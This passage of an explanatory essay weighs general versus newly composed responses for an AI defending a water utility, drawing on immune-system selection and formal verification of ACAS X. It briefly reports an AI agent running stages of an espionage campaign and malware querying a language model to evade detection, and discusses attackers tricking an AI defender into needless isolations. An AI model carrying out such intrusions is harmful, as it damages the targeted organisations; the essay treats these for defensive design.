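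The account with the highest possible score belonged to an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers used 30 techniques, no more than several low-risk accounts did. They stood out because their AI agent carried out many stages of the attack in sequence, deciding for itself what to do next and which data to collect. ATT&CK had no category for this at the time. MITRE has since added techniques that involve AI, along with a campaign in which attackers used AI to breach Mexican government systems.

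An attack like this tests the speed of the utility's responses more than its list of available responses. If the AI isolates one computer, the attacker's agent can immediately try another, so a defender that waits for a person to approve each isolation may fall behind. But isolating a computer works the same way whether a person or an AI agent is directing the attack.

Mandiant also found malware that tries to avoid detection by consulting a language model while it runs. This makes the attack harder to recognise, but isolation would cut the malware off from an outside model. Isolation would help less against QUIETVAULT, a credential stealer that looks for AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, unless the computer was isolated before the program sent anything out.

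Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches. The evidence could soon change. Guru and colleagues studied generally available models, but they describe Anthropic's more advanced Claude Mythos Preview as close to the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. If attackers obtain such abilities, the number of zero-days may rise sharply. Repairs would then be more urgent, but a new way into an office computer would not by itself require a new response.

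### Why general responses work

A general response removes something that many different attacks need. Isolation cuts a computer's connection to the network. Shutdown also stops programs that can do damage without outside instructions.

**Blocking by default** works before anyone detects an attack. The utility lists the programs and connections it needs, and its computers refuse everything else. New malware can't run because it isn't on the list, even if nobody recognises it as malware. Because the list describes permitted activity, its length doesn't limit how many attacks it can stop. But the utility must keep the list up to date, or legitimate new programs won't work.

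Attackers can get around blocking by default by using only what the utility permits. Mandiant reports that intruders often rely on legitimate tools, such as PowerShell, which automates tasks, and PsExec, which runs programs on other computers. The utility's own administrators may need both.

A general response must also act on the system under attack. In a 2025 campaign, callers persuaded employees to authorise an attacker-controlled application in an online service their organisation used. The attackers could then copy data directly from the service. Isolating every computer in the office would not have stopped them, because the data did not pass through the office. "Withdraw an application's access" would have worked, and any organisation could include it in its list of responses.

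Attackers can also target the equipment that carries out the response. Of the 90 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted, 21 were in security and networking products for organisations. If an intruder controls the utility's firewall, instructing it to block an address may achieve nothing.

### When the response comes too late

Isolation can prevent only harm that has not yet happened. Mandiant's investigations found that intruders had typically been in a network for 14 days before anyone detected them, up from 11 days the year before. An AI that isolates a computer within a second of the alarm does little good if the intruder stole the data a week earlier. Open composition would not help either, because no command the AI could write would undo the theft.

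Some attacks leave very little time to respond even when detection is good. Criminals often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another using the access for something more damaging, such as ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a summary of Mandiant's findings, reports that the median time between the first access and this hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so a hand-over does not mean that the files are already locked. But defenders may no longer have a working day to consider an alarm that looks minor.

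Once ransomware has locked a computer, isolating the computer keeps the ransomware from spreading, and restoring from backup repairs the damage. Mandiant found that ransomware groups increasingly attack backups, as well as the systems that manage accounts and virtual machines. If an attack destroyed the backups, the AI would still have "restore a computer from backup" on its list but couldn't carry it out. The utility could prepare by keeping a copy that nobody can alter from the network, since composing a new response during the attack would not recover the lost backup.

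### When stopping does harm

Shutdown is a good general response only if the system is safe once stopped. An office computer usually is, but a nuclear reactor needs cooling that keeps working after shutdown, because radioactive decay in the fuel continues to produce heat after the chain reaction stops.

The water utility has a similar problem with its pumps. Stopping them lowers the pressure but eventually leaves the taps dry. The utility needs a response that lowers the pressure while water keeps flowing, and its engineers have to know the plant to design one.

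Uncertainty can stop the pumps just as an attack on them could. If ransomware has locked the office computers and nobody knows whether the intruder has also reached the control system, the utility's managers might stop the pumps as a precaution, even though nobody has tampered with them. A defender can use a general response without finding out how the attack works, but may then stop much more than necessary.

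### When the attacker wants the response

An attacker could provoke the AI into isolating healthy computers, for example by sending traffic that appears to come from them and resembles known malware. General responses are particularly easy to misuse in this way because the AI can carry them out on little evidence.

The utility could limit the AI to ten isolations an hour unless a person approves more. An attacker who fakes infections could then disconnect at most ten computers in the first hour. But if a real infection reached thirty computers, the AI would have to leave twenty of them connected while it waited for approval. The utility could also forbid the AI to isolate its most important computers. This would protect them from provoked outages but make them the best places for an intruder to hide. Better evidence of infection would ease both problems.

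### How many needless isolations are tolerable?

Even without an attacker who provokes them, false alarms cost money. Suppose the AI judges each of the utility's 100 office computers once an hour, which makes 100 × 24 × 365 = 876,000 judgements a year. A needless isolation costs $500 in lost work and checking. The utility expects one serious intrusion every two years, and in 80% of cases the AI isolates the right computer in time, which saves $500,000. (All these figures are invented.)

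The expected saving is 0.5 × 0.8 × $500,000 = $200,000 a year. Automatic isolation therefore pays for itself if there are fewer than $200,000 / $500 = 400 needless isolations a year, or one false alarm in 2,190 judgements (about 0.046%). Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 876 needless isolations a year and cost $438,000, more than twice what the utility saves. A rate of 0.01% would produce about 88 and cost roughly $44,000.

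The single computer that controls the pumps also gets one judgement an hour. Isolating it needlessly might cost $200,000, because crews would have to operate the pumps by hand and part of the town would lose its water. Suppose an intruder reaches this computer once in twenty years, and timely isolation saves $2 million in 80% of those cases.

| | 100 office computers | Pump control computer |
|---|---|---|
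| Judgements a year | 876,000 | 8,760 |
| Cost of a needless isolation | $500 | $200,000 |
| Expected saving a year | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| Break-even number of needless isolations | 400 a year | 0.4 a year |
| Highest tolerable false-alarm rate | 1 in 2,190 | 1 in 21,900 |

The utility can tolerate isolating the control computer needlessly only once in two and a half years, and its detector must be ten times more reliable than the one for the office. If isolation leaves the pumps running at a dangerous setting, it may save almost nothing, and then no rate of false alarms is tolerable.

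At the break-even rate for the office, the AI makes 1,000 needless isolations for every one that stops an intrusion. Staff would probably switch it off long before false alarms became that frequent. The calculation also assumes false alarms are spread over the year, so each costs the same $500. An attacker who provokes 100 of them on the same morning stops all work in the office, which could cost far more than $50,000.

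## Does the immune system invent new responses?

The human immune system can defeat viruses that no human has met before. It makes receptors largely at random and multiplies the cells whose receptors fit the invader, so it invents new ways of recognising an attack. It is less clear whether it also invents new responses. Most of what the body does to an invader after recognising it comes from a short inherited list, but a new antibody can also stop a virus by sticking to it.

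### How the body makes new receptors

Two kinds of white blood cell do this work. B cells develop in the bone marrow and can later release their receptors into the blood as antibodies. T cells mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest, and recognise peptides (short pieces of protein) that other cells display on their surface. Anything a receptor can bind to is an antigen, whether it belongs to a virus or to the body itself. Each B or T cell normally carries many copies of a single receptor.

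A developing cell makes its receptor genes by cutting out gene segments and joining them, since the genome has no finished gene for each receptor. According to *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire* (Sodi, Cowley and colleagues, 2026), one of the two chains of a human T-cell receptor combines one of 45 segments with one of 50, which gives 2,250 combinations. The other chain takes one segment each from groups of 48, 2 and 13, which gives 1,248. Pairing the two chains gives about 2.8 million possible receptors.

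Most of the variety comes from the joints, where enzymes remove some letters of DNA and add others at random. This raises the number of possible DNA sequences to about 7.7 × 10^46. But many of these sequences produce the same protein or none that works, and some are far more likely than others. Sodi and colleagues therefore also estimated the probability that two independently made receptors would be identical, which was 4.8 × 10^-14. The probability would be the same if there were about 2 × 10^13 possible receptors, all equally likely.

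Each person carries only a tiny sample of the possible T cell receptors. An adult has roughly 10^11 naive T cells, meaning cells that have not yet met their antigen, with at least 10^8 different receptors among them. Some estimates put the number of possible receptors as high as about 10^15, and *How many TCR clonotypes does a body maintain?* points out that one T cell for each would together weigh about 500 kg. The sample usually suffices because one receptor can bind several antigens, and as many as 500 different receptors may bind the same peptide.

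*The Structure of Vertebrate Antigen Receptor Repertoires* (Boehm and Giorgetti, 2026) explains that lampreys and hagfish, which are jawless fish, also assemble receptors from inherited pieces, but researchers have found no random additions at the joints. In principle, a biologist could work out every receptor a lamprey might make. Like the responses the water utility's AI can build from its five primitives, these receptors are numerous but all made of known parts. Human receptors are closer to open composition.

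### A first infection and a repeat

When a cell's receptor binds an antigen and the cell also receives the necessary signals from other cells, it starts to divide. Its descendants carry the same receptor, so the few cells that can bind the antigen become many. Immunologists call this clonal expansion.

The immune system takes time to respond to a new infection. Sodi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately infected healthy volunteers with the virus that causes COVID-19 and took blood every day. The volunteers had presumably never been exposed to the virus, and the responding T-cell clones appeared within a few days. Antibodies usually take one to two weeks to reach useful levels after a first infection, but only a few days after a repeat infection.

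The repeat response is faster because some of the multiplied cells survive as memory cells. If a memory clone starts out 100 times larger than a new one, it is between six and seven doublings ahead. Assuming two doublings a day, that saves more than three days.

B cells can also improve their receptors during an infection. They gather in germinal centres, temporary structures in the lymph nodes and spleen, where their antibody genes mutate at a high rate as they divide. The mutated cells compete for antigen and for help from T cells. Those that bind well survive and may go through further rounds of mutation, while most of the others die. This process, called affinity maturation, produces antibodies that bind more tightly than any the body had at the start.

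Germinal centres select B cells for binding to the invader, not for safety. Fraczek, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Viral subversion of B-cell tolerance*, note that a mutated B cell that binds strongly to the body's own tissue can therefore survive this selection, and a later checkpoint has to remove it. An AI that improves its own commands by measuring only whether they stop the attack would have the same problem, since it might give a perfect score to a command that shuts off the water.

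### Is a new antibody a new response?

The body has only a few ways of harming an invader, whichever receptor recognises it. Killer T cells destroy infected cells. Other T cells release cytokines, signalling proteins that direct the rest of the immune system. Antibodies mark microbes for other cells to eat and can activate complement, a group of blood proteins that punctures some bacteria. Humans have five main classes of antibody, which differ in where they go and what they trigger. Humans also have a few broad types of coordinated response, such as one for microbes inside cells and another for parasitic worms. All of these are inherited, and people do not develop a new class of antibody in response to a new virus.

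If these effects count as the responses, the immune system combines open-ended recognition with a closed vocabulary. A designer who copied it would put most of the effort into detecting new attacks and keep a short list of general responses such as isolation. The AI would only need to recognise when and where to use existing commands.

But some antibodies work without any of these effects. If an antibody covers the part of a virus that attaches to human cells, the virus can't get in, even if no complement or killer cells arrive. Recognising the virus is then enough to stop it. The body did not have that antibody before the infection, or had only a weaker version of it, so it is fair to call the antibody a new response. A designer who followed this model would let the AI make something new for each attack, such as a filter that drops one kind of malformed pump command.

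The structure of an antibody suggests a compromise between the two designs. Its binding tips vary almost without limit, while its stem is one of a few inherited types. The equivalent for the utility would be a listed response with a blank in it, such as "drop every message that matches this pattern", where the AI writes the pattern. This would add only one entry to the list but allow an unlimited number of filters. A pattern that is too broad would also drop legitimate commands, just as an antibody can attack healthy tissue. The utility would therefore need to check the patterns, even though it had approved the action.

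Neither way of counting supports letting an AI write any code, because a new antibody can bind to a new target but can't give the body a new organ or a new way of killing.

### How the body tests new receptors

Receptors made at random often bind to the body's own molecules, so the thymus screens developing T cells. In positive selection, a T cell dies unless it binds at least weakly to the molecules that display peptides, because it would otherwise be useless. In negative selection, T cells that bind too strongly to the body's own peptides usually die, because they might be dangerous.

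Yates (2014), in *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection*, reviewed measurements, mostly from mice, and found wide agreement that 5% or less of the cells that begin the tests reach maturity. About 75–80% fail positive selection. Most studies found that 20–50% of the rest survive negative selection, although one estimate was as high as 90%.

Sawicka, Stritesky and colleagues (2014), in *From pre-DP, post-DP, SP4, and SP8 Thymocyte Cell Counts*, combined cell counts from mice with a mathematical model and estimated much harsher negative selection. In their estimate, 65.8% of cells die at the first stage for lack of a signal, and 91.7% of the remainder die at the next because they bind too strongly. About 2.8% (34.2% × 8.3%) survive both stages, before some further losses. The studies' totals are therefore closer than their estimates of how many cells die for each reason. This is partly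 because dying cells are hard to count. *Modeling the Dynamics of T-Cell Development in the Thymus* explains that other cells clear them away extremely fast.

B cells go through similar tests in the bone marrow. A B cell that binds to the body's own molecules may die, become unresponsive, or rearrange its receptor genes and be tested again. Fraczek and colleagues report that 55–75% of newly made B cells are self-reactive. The share falls to about 40% among cells that have just left the marrow and about 20% among mature B cells in the blood and tissues.

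Some self-reactive T cells also escape deletion. *CD8+ T cell self-tolerance permits responsiveness but limits tissue damage* cites one group's estimate that up to 4% of killer-type T cells outside the thymus are specific for the body's own peptides. *Humanized Mice Reveal New Insights Into the Thymic Selection* describes an experiment with human T cells that recognise a particular human peptide. These cells grew to nearly half of all killer-type T cells in the blood of mice without the peptide, while far fewer remained in mice that had it. The experiment started with unusually many such cells, which probably made deletion easier to see than usual.

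One likely reason for the escapes is that a T cell meets only some of the body's peptides during its few days of testing. Sodi and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate of 1–5% in humans. If each peptide has a 5% chance of turning up in the test, a receptor that reacts dangerously to just one peptide passes 95% of the time, while a receptor that reacts to 50 passes only 7.7% of the time (0.95^50). With a 1% chance per peptide, the figures are 99% and 60.5%. The thymus is therefore much better at removing receptors that react to many peptides than at removing those with a single dangerous target.

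The thymus tests a T cell's receptor against only some of the body's molecules, so passing the test doesn't prove that the receptor won't react to the others.

The body relies on further checks after the cells have left the thymus. Regulatory T cells, many of which recognise the body's own antigens, suppress other cells that would attack the same tissue. Some researchers also think that T cells attack only when enough of them respond together, which Sodi and colleagues call quorum sensing. Suppose an attack needs five cells and the body starts with ten that recognise a certain peptide. The thymus would then need to remove only six of them to prevent an attack. Nobody yet knows how much each of these mechanisms contributes.

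### Autoimmune disease as an error rate

When all the checks fail, the immune system may attack healthy tissue, causing an autoimmune disease such as type 1 diabetes or rheumatoid arthritis. In *Estimation of prevalence of autoimmune diseases in the United States*, Abend, He and colleagues (2024) searched the records of six large medical systems for 105 such diseases. They estimated that 4.6% of the US population had been diagnosed with at least one between 2011 and 2022.

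Other estimates are higher. *Sex-specific and regional differences in the prevalence of diagnosed autoimmune diseases* gives 8.6% for people with statutory health insurance in Germany in 2022, and *Evolving understanding of autoimmune mechanisms and new therapeutic strategies of autoimmune disorders* reports about 10% from a British study of 22 million people. The estimates differ partly because studies include different diseases and count cases differently. Abend and colleagues required two diagnosis codes at least 30 days apart, because American doctors often enter a provisional diagnosis to justify a test. For six diseases they checked, accepting a single code would have raised the number of cases by 31–53%.

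These percentages measure the failure of the screening only roughly, because genes and infections also influence who becomes ill, and many people have self-reactive cells that never harm them. The error rate also depends heavily on whether one counts receptors or people. A person carries over 100 million different T-cell receptors, so the rate of serious errors per receptor is tiny, but the rate per person is somewhere between one in 22 and one in ten. A water utility with one network should care about the rate per network, because one disastrous command can cut off the town's water even if the defender has written thousands of good ones.

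Infections can also lead the immune system to attack healthy tissue. According to Fraczek and colleagues, a virus may carry a protein that resembles one of the body's own, so that antibodies against the virus also bind to healthy tissue. Inflammation and help from T cells can also reactivate B cells that the earlier checks had silenced but not destroyed. An attacker can deliberately cause a similar error in an automated defence by provoking needless isolations.

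### Dividing a limited number of receptors

The body can maintain only a limited number of cells, so having more receptors against one pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) leaves fewer against the rest. In *How a well-adapted immune system is organized*, Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2014) calculated the best way to divide receptors among pathogens. In their model, the next infection is pathogen *a* with probability Q_a. The pathogen then meets receptors at random, and the harm grows until one recognises it.

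In the simplest version, each receptor recognises exactly one pathogen and the harm is proportional to the number of meetings. If a share P_a of the receptors fits pathogen *a*, recognition takes 1/P_a meetings on average. The expected harm is then the sum of Q_a/P_a over all pathogens. Since the shares must add up to one, the harm is smallest when moving a few receptors from one pathogen to another no longer helps, which happens when Q_a/P_a² is the same for all of them. Hence:

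P_a ∝ √Q_a

Suppose one pathogen causes 90% of infections and another causes the remaining 10%. The common one is nine times as frequent but should get only three times as many receptors, so the best division is 75% to 25%. Recognising an infection then takes an average of 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 meetings. An equal division would raise the average to 2, as would a division of 90% to 10%. Mayer and colleagues also multiply frequency by severity, so the best division can give a rare but deadly infection as many receptors as a common mild one.

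The result depends on how the harm grows. If it accelerates, the best division is more even. If it levels off, or happens all at once after a delay, the best use of limited resources may be to have no receptors at all for the rarest pathogens, because those receptors would probably respond too late to matter.

Real receptors are cross-reactive, meaning that each recognises a range of similar antigens. When Mayer and colleagues included cross-reactivity in their model, the best repertoire usually shrank to a limited number of distinct receptors, spaced about one receptor's recognition range apart. In one simple case, where the pathogens form a bell curve along a single dimension, one very broad receptor was enough. Similarly, a finite list of responses can cover many threats if each response works against a range of similar ones.

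However, the model assumes that infections come at random from a fixed distribution that the host can estimate. An attacker who knows that the receptors are divided 75% to 25% can use the rare pathogen every time, so that recognition takes 4 meetings on average instead of 1.6. With an equal division, it would take 2.

*How a well-adapting immune system remembers* (Mayer, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2018) models pathogen frequencies that change over time. The host starts with a small count for every pathogen and adds one to a pathogen's count after each infection with it. Between infections, the counts drift back towards their starting values. The host divides its receptors according to the counts. Some forgetting is useful because older infections become less informative about future ones as the environment changes.

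Memory helps most when only a few of the possible pathogens are around. One simulated setting had 2,000 possible pathogens but effectively only about 40 at a time. By the researchers' rule of thumb, some 40 infections, rather than thousands, would then be enough to cut the expected harm roughly in half. But the host has to start with the right assumptions about how pathogens come and go. Similarly, a defender that remembers past attacks would do well against criminals who reuse their methods, but might badly misjudge an attacker who changes methods because the defender has learned the old ones.

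### Artificial immune systems

Computer scientists have built defences on the same principle. *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) proposed an algorithm modelled on negative selection in the thymus. It represents the normal state of a computer's files as a collection of strings, generates random detectors, and discards every detector that matches a normal string. It then keeps checking the files against the remaining detectors, and a match means that something has changed, so nobody has to describe any attack in advance.

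A detector matches a string if the two agree in a certain number of neighbouring positions. This rule lets one detector cover many strings, but it creates holes, which are abnormal strings that no permitted detector can match. Suppose strings have four binary digits, a match requires three neighbouring digits, and the normal strings are 0111 and 1110. The string 0110 is abnormal, and a detector can match it only by starting with 011 or ending with 110. A detector that starts with 011 also matches 0111, and one that ends with 110 also matches 1110, so the algorithm discards every detector that could find 0110. The same happens with 1111, so two of the 14 abnormal strings are undetectable, however many detectors one generates. Requiring all four digits to match would remove the holes, but each detector would cover only one string.

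Sodi and colleagues found little evidence that removing self-reactive cells leaves comparable holes in human immunity, where no remaining cell can recognise certain pathogens. Such holes seem plausible because many pathogen peptides differ from one of the body's own by a single amino acid. Incomplete screening in the thymus may prevent them, but it also makes the later checks necessary.

The algorithm also becomes impractical as the number of normal strings grows, because fewer random detectors pass the screening. Suppose a detector has a 1% chance of matching any given normal string, independently of the others. With 1,000 normal strings, it passes with probability 0.99^1,000, or about once in 23,000 attempts. With 2,000, it passes about once in 540 million. Kim and Bentley (2001), in *An Evaluation of Negative Selection in an Artificial Immune System for Network Intrusion Detection*, ran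 into a severe problem of this kind with real network traffic. Elberfeld and Textor (2011), in *Negative Selection Algorithms on Strings with Efficient Training and Linear-Time Classification*, later found a much faster way to get the same answers, without generating the detectors one by one. The holes remained because they come from the matching rule.

In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) added a single, general response to anomaly detection. Their software watched the requests that a program makes to the operating system and slowed the program down when the requests looked unusual, with longer delays for more anomalies. A false alarm might delay a program only briefly, while a real attack could slow almost to a halt. The software could recognise attacks that nobody had described, but it could respond only by slowing the program down.

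### What the body can afford to lose

The body can discard most of the receptors it tests because losing a single cell matters very little. A young mouse's thymus exports one to three million mature T cells a day, after losing at least 19 of every 20 candidates. The utility can't test commands this way, by trying twenty on its pumps and keeping the best one.

The body also has time to develop a new response, because other defences, such as fever and the innate immune system, hold the infection back during the days a new T-cell clone needs to grow. A network intruder may leave only seconds for trial and error. A defender that composes responses would therefore need a way to hold the attacker back while it works, and isolation is an obvious candidate.

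Evolution can improve a species' defences even when the changes kill some animals. A gene that gives some of its carriers an autoimmune disease can still spread if it saves more of them from infection. Adaptive immunity arose about 550 million years ago. Boehm and Giorgetti argue that its range of receptors was at first small enough to be fairly harmless, and that it grew in step with better screening. Natural selection did not simply favour as much diversity as possible. Deep-sea anglerfish have even lost adaptive immunity and probably survive with a strengthened version of the older, inherited defences. Designers could likewise give an automated defender more freedom only as their ways of checking it improve. But a water utility can't find out how much freedom is safe by letting a few hundred towns lose their supply.

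Software has one advantage over animals, which is that engineers can copy a defender, let it fail in a simulation, and send the correction to every customer. A person who survives an infection can't pass on their T cells to other people. But copying also removes a protection. Most T-cell receptors are unique to one person, and in the model by Mayer and colleagues, two hosts facing the same pathogens can have largely different receptors with about the same coverage. A virus that evades one person's defences may therefore not evade another's. If 500 utilities buy the same defender, an attacker who finds one gap can use it against all of them.

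## What can be verified about a fixed list of responses?

The thymus tests T cells incompletely, but engineers with a fixed list of responses can sometimes prove that a response is safe in every situation their model describes. The proof depends on the model, though, and a new attack may be one that the model leaves out.

### What a proof about one response establishes

Logicians write such a result as p → [α]q, where α is the response, p is the precondition and q is the property the response must keep. The formula means that if p is true at the start, q will be true however the response turns out. Unlike a test, which tries only some of the possible outcomes, a proof covers all of them, even if there are infinitely many.

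Suppose α is "isolate a computer" and q is "the chlorine in the water stays between 0.2 and 4 milligrams per litre". (The figures are invented.) The proof is short for a computer in the utility's billing office. If nothing on that computer can affect the dosing equipment, isolating it does not change the chlorine level.

If the AI isolates the computer that controls the chlorine dosing, however, that computer stops receiving readings from the flow meter, and the dosing pump carries on at its last rate. Suppose that during the day 500 cubic metres of water flow through the plant each hour and the pump adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, or 1,000 grams an hour. When the flow drops to 200 cubic metres an hour at night, the same 1,000 grams produce 5 milligrams per litre, which is over the limit.

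But if the AI isolates the computer at night, the pump is adding only 400 grams an hour. Even at the daily peak of 600 cubic metres, the water contains 0.67 milligrams per litre, which is acceptable. An engineer who tested the isolation one night would therefore find nothing wrong.

To prove that isolation is safe for this computer, the engineer needs a stricter precondition. The pump's rate must be at least 0.2 × 600 = 120 grams an hour and at most 4 × 200 = 800. The chlorine then stays within its limits at every flow between 200 and 600 cubic metres an hour. The AI may isolate the dosing computer when the rate is in this range, and must choose another response otherwise.

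This proof does not show that isolation stops the intruder. Doing nothing might also keep the chlorine within its limits. Proving that a response defeats an attack requires a model of the attacker as well as the plant.

### Sixteen advisories for pilots

Researchers have tried to verify a real closed vocabulary in aircraft collision avoidance. Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been developing a successor, ACAS X. A team of researchers worked with its designers on a development version, run 13, and reported the results in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) and *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin,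 Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016).

ACAS X has 16 advisories for an encounter with one other aircraft, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and a message that no action is necessary. None is an instruction to turn. ACAS X chooses among them using a huge table of scores. The designers gave a near-collision a large penalty and each advisory a small one, because needless advisories disturb pilots. They then computed which choice has the best expected score in each situation.

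Because the table is too large to verify directly, the researchers worked out a safe region for each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory cannot lead to a near-collision. They define a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The model assumes that both aircraft fly in a straight line as seen from above, and that the other aircraft never changes its vertical speed. The pilot starts to comply within a fixed delay, typically five seconds, and then accelerates towards the advised vertical speed at no less than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Before complying, the pilot may climb or descend at will, up to a maximum acceleration.

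One can find the safe region for a "climb" advisory by tracing the path of a pilot who complies as slowly as the model permits. Every other permitted path lies above this one, so a second aircraft that stays far enough below it is at a safe distance from all of them.

Suppose a pilot in level flight receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. Another aircraft is flying level at the same altitude and will come within 500 feet horizontally in 12 seconds. The pilot reacts after three seconds and has nine seconds left. A quarter of gravity is about 8.04 feet per second squared, so the aircraft climbs

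25 × 9 − 25² / (2 × 8.04) ≈ 186 feet,

where the subtraction accounts for the time it takes to reach full speed. That is enough. But the pilot may have been starting a descent when the advisory arrived. With a downward acceleration of a third of gravity during the three-second delay, the aircraft is still about 26 feet below its original altitude when the other one arrives, and the result is a near-collision. The advisory is therefore outside its safe region. With 20 seconds' warning, the same calculation leaves the aircraft about 170 feet above its original altitude, and the advisory is safe.

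The researchers proved their regions correct with KeYmaera, a program that checks every step of such proofs. The basic argument is that an intruder in the safe region stays there as long as the pilot complies, and no point in the safe region is a near-collision. The guarantee therefore has no time limit. It also holds if ACAS X changes its advisory repeatedly, provided each new advisory is safe when the pilot receives it.

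### Where the table and the proof disagreed

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the safe regions with the advisories in the table, which has entries for 648.6 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. Assuming a three-second delay, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples (2.3%), in which the table's advisory was outside its safe region although another advisory would have been safe.

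The other 97.7% include situations in which no available advisory was provably safe. For example, if two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude and are already too close, no advisory on the list will help. Among the roughly 196 billion combinations with no earlier advisory in force, the 2016 paper found about 15 billion counterexamples (8%) and another 10 to 13 billion without a provably safe advisory (5–7%), depending on the assumptions about the pilot. ACAS X may have chosen badly from an adequate list in the counterexamples, but the list itself may have been inadequate in the other cases.

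These percentages are not accident probabilities. The table includes situations that rarely occur in flight, and the safe regions are deliberately cautious, so an advisory outside its region may still be harmless.

In some counterexamples, however, the advice was plainly bad. In one, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another aircraft, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, is descending at the same rate and will arrive in about 22 seconds. If neither pilot did anything, they would pass more than 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off after gaining another 155 feet, and the other aircraft, still descending, passes within 67 feet vertically. The researchers traced this mainly to poor timing estimates, which the designers then began improving. The designers' own simulations had turned up a similar "do not climb" case, so such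 faults could also be found without verification.

Many other counterexamples were false alarms, because ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. The designers objected that the proof was too strict because it assumed the pilot would follow each advisory forever. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also accepted advisories that a later one could still correct. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples in the whole table. In one of them, the pilot is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute and the table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The strongest descent on the list, 2,500 feet per minute, is then not enough to avoid the other aircraft, though climbing from the start would have avoided it.

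Even this enormous comparison did not verify ACAS X. ACAS X interpolates between the table's entries, and the researchers checked only the entries, so they call the comparison a thorough test. They also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. They did prove that the safe regions are correct within the model. They suggested building these regions into ACAS X so that it would replace an unproven advisory with a proven one where possible.

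### Überlingen

The proof also assumes that pilots comply. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The collision killed everyone on both planes, 71 people in all, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

Both aircraft had TCAS, which issued compatible advisories. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the timing. At 21:34:49, an air traffic controller in Zurich, who had noticed the danger late, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew descended. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb, but the commander followed the controller, who soon repeated the instruction. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the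 advisories.

The investigators concluded that both crews followed the procedures they had learned. The Tupolev's operations manual put the controller's instructions above TCAS, while the Boeing operator's manual clearly required the crew to obey TCAS. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU also found the international rules ambiguous.

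A proof that the climb was safe would not have prevented this accident, because it would have applied only if the pilot had climbed. The model that Jeannin and colleagues later used for ACAS X would not have fitted either, because the other aircraft was changing its vertical speed in response to its own advisory. Assumptions about what people will do become reliable only through training and consistent rules. At the water utility, a technician might reconnect an isolated computer because the manufacturer's support staff asked for access, and a proof that assumed the computer would stay isolated would no longer apply.

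### When an attack breaks the model

The Überlingen collision was unintentional, but an attacker can look for whichever of the theorem's assumptions is easiest to break. In the example with 12 seconds' warning, a pilot who complied immediately after the delay climbed 186 feet and cleared the other aircraft. If the other pilot deliberately climbs at 1,000 feet per minute, that aircraft gains 200 feet in the same time, and only 14 feet separate them. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the other pilot has broken one of its assumptions.

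The utility's proof about chlorine assumes that the dosing pump keeps its last rate after isolation. Malware already on the dosing computer could raise the rate once the computer is cut off. The operators could no longer correct it over the network, so isolation would increase the danger despite its valid safety proof.

An attack can invalidate the proof even when the response defeats the intruder. Suppose an intruder forges the pump's reported rate as 700 grams an hour when it is really 1,000. The AI concludes that the precondition holds and isolates the computer. The intruder loses control, but the chlorine still rises to 5 milligrams per litre that night. The list covered the attack, but the proof no longer guaranteed that the response was safe.

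Conversely, the false pump commands may leave every assumption about isolation and chlorine intact, so all the proofs still hold even though no listed response works. For each new attack, engineers therefore have to check both whether a listed response works and whether the proofs about it still apply.

The engineers can reduce the danger by making fewer assumptions. If the proof allowed for any pump rate after isolation, malware on the dosing computer could not invalidate it. But isolation would then never be provably safe for this computer unless something else, such as a mechanical limit on the pump, kept the dose down. Jeannin and colleagues faced the same difficulty. The more violently their model allowed pilots to manoeuvre before complying, the more situations it contained in which no advisory was provably safe.

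### How long does it take to extend the list?

When an attack reveals a gap in the list, the utility is exposed until someone writes, checks and installs a new response. If writing takes two days, checking five and installing one, the exposure lasts eight days. An AI that writes the response instantly would still leave six days of exposure.

A new response is quicker to check when it fits an existing proof. The proofs by Jeannin and colleagues treat the advised vertical speed as a variable, so a new advisory to climb at 2,000 feet per minute would need no new proof of its safe region. However, the designers had recently added an advisory to level off when there are several other aircraft, which did not fit the same form and was not covered by the proofs.

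Engineers can also rewrite a condition without starting again, if they prove that the old and new versions are equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the ACAS X theorem as an example. But the comparison of the safe regions with the table is harder to reuse. It took about eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each, and a new version of the table would need a new comparison.

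The utility could similarly prove that "set the pump pressure to X" is safe for every X within a certain range. Its engineers could then add particular settings in minutes. They would still have to check that each setting was in the range and that the software handled it as the proof assumed. Combining several proven actions and checking new code both raise further problems.

### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

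The security company CrowdStrike used a similar division between a slow-changing framework and quick additions, but relied on testing rather than proof. Its Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for attacks and can block them. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

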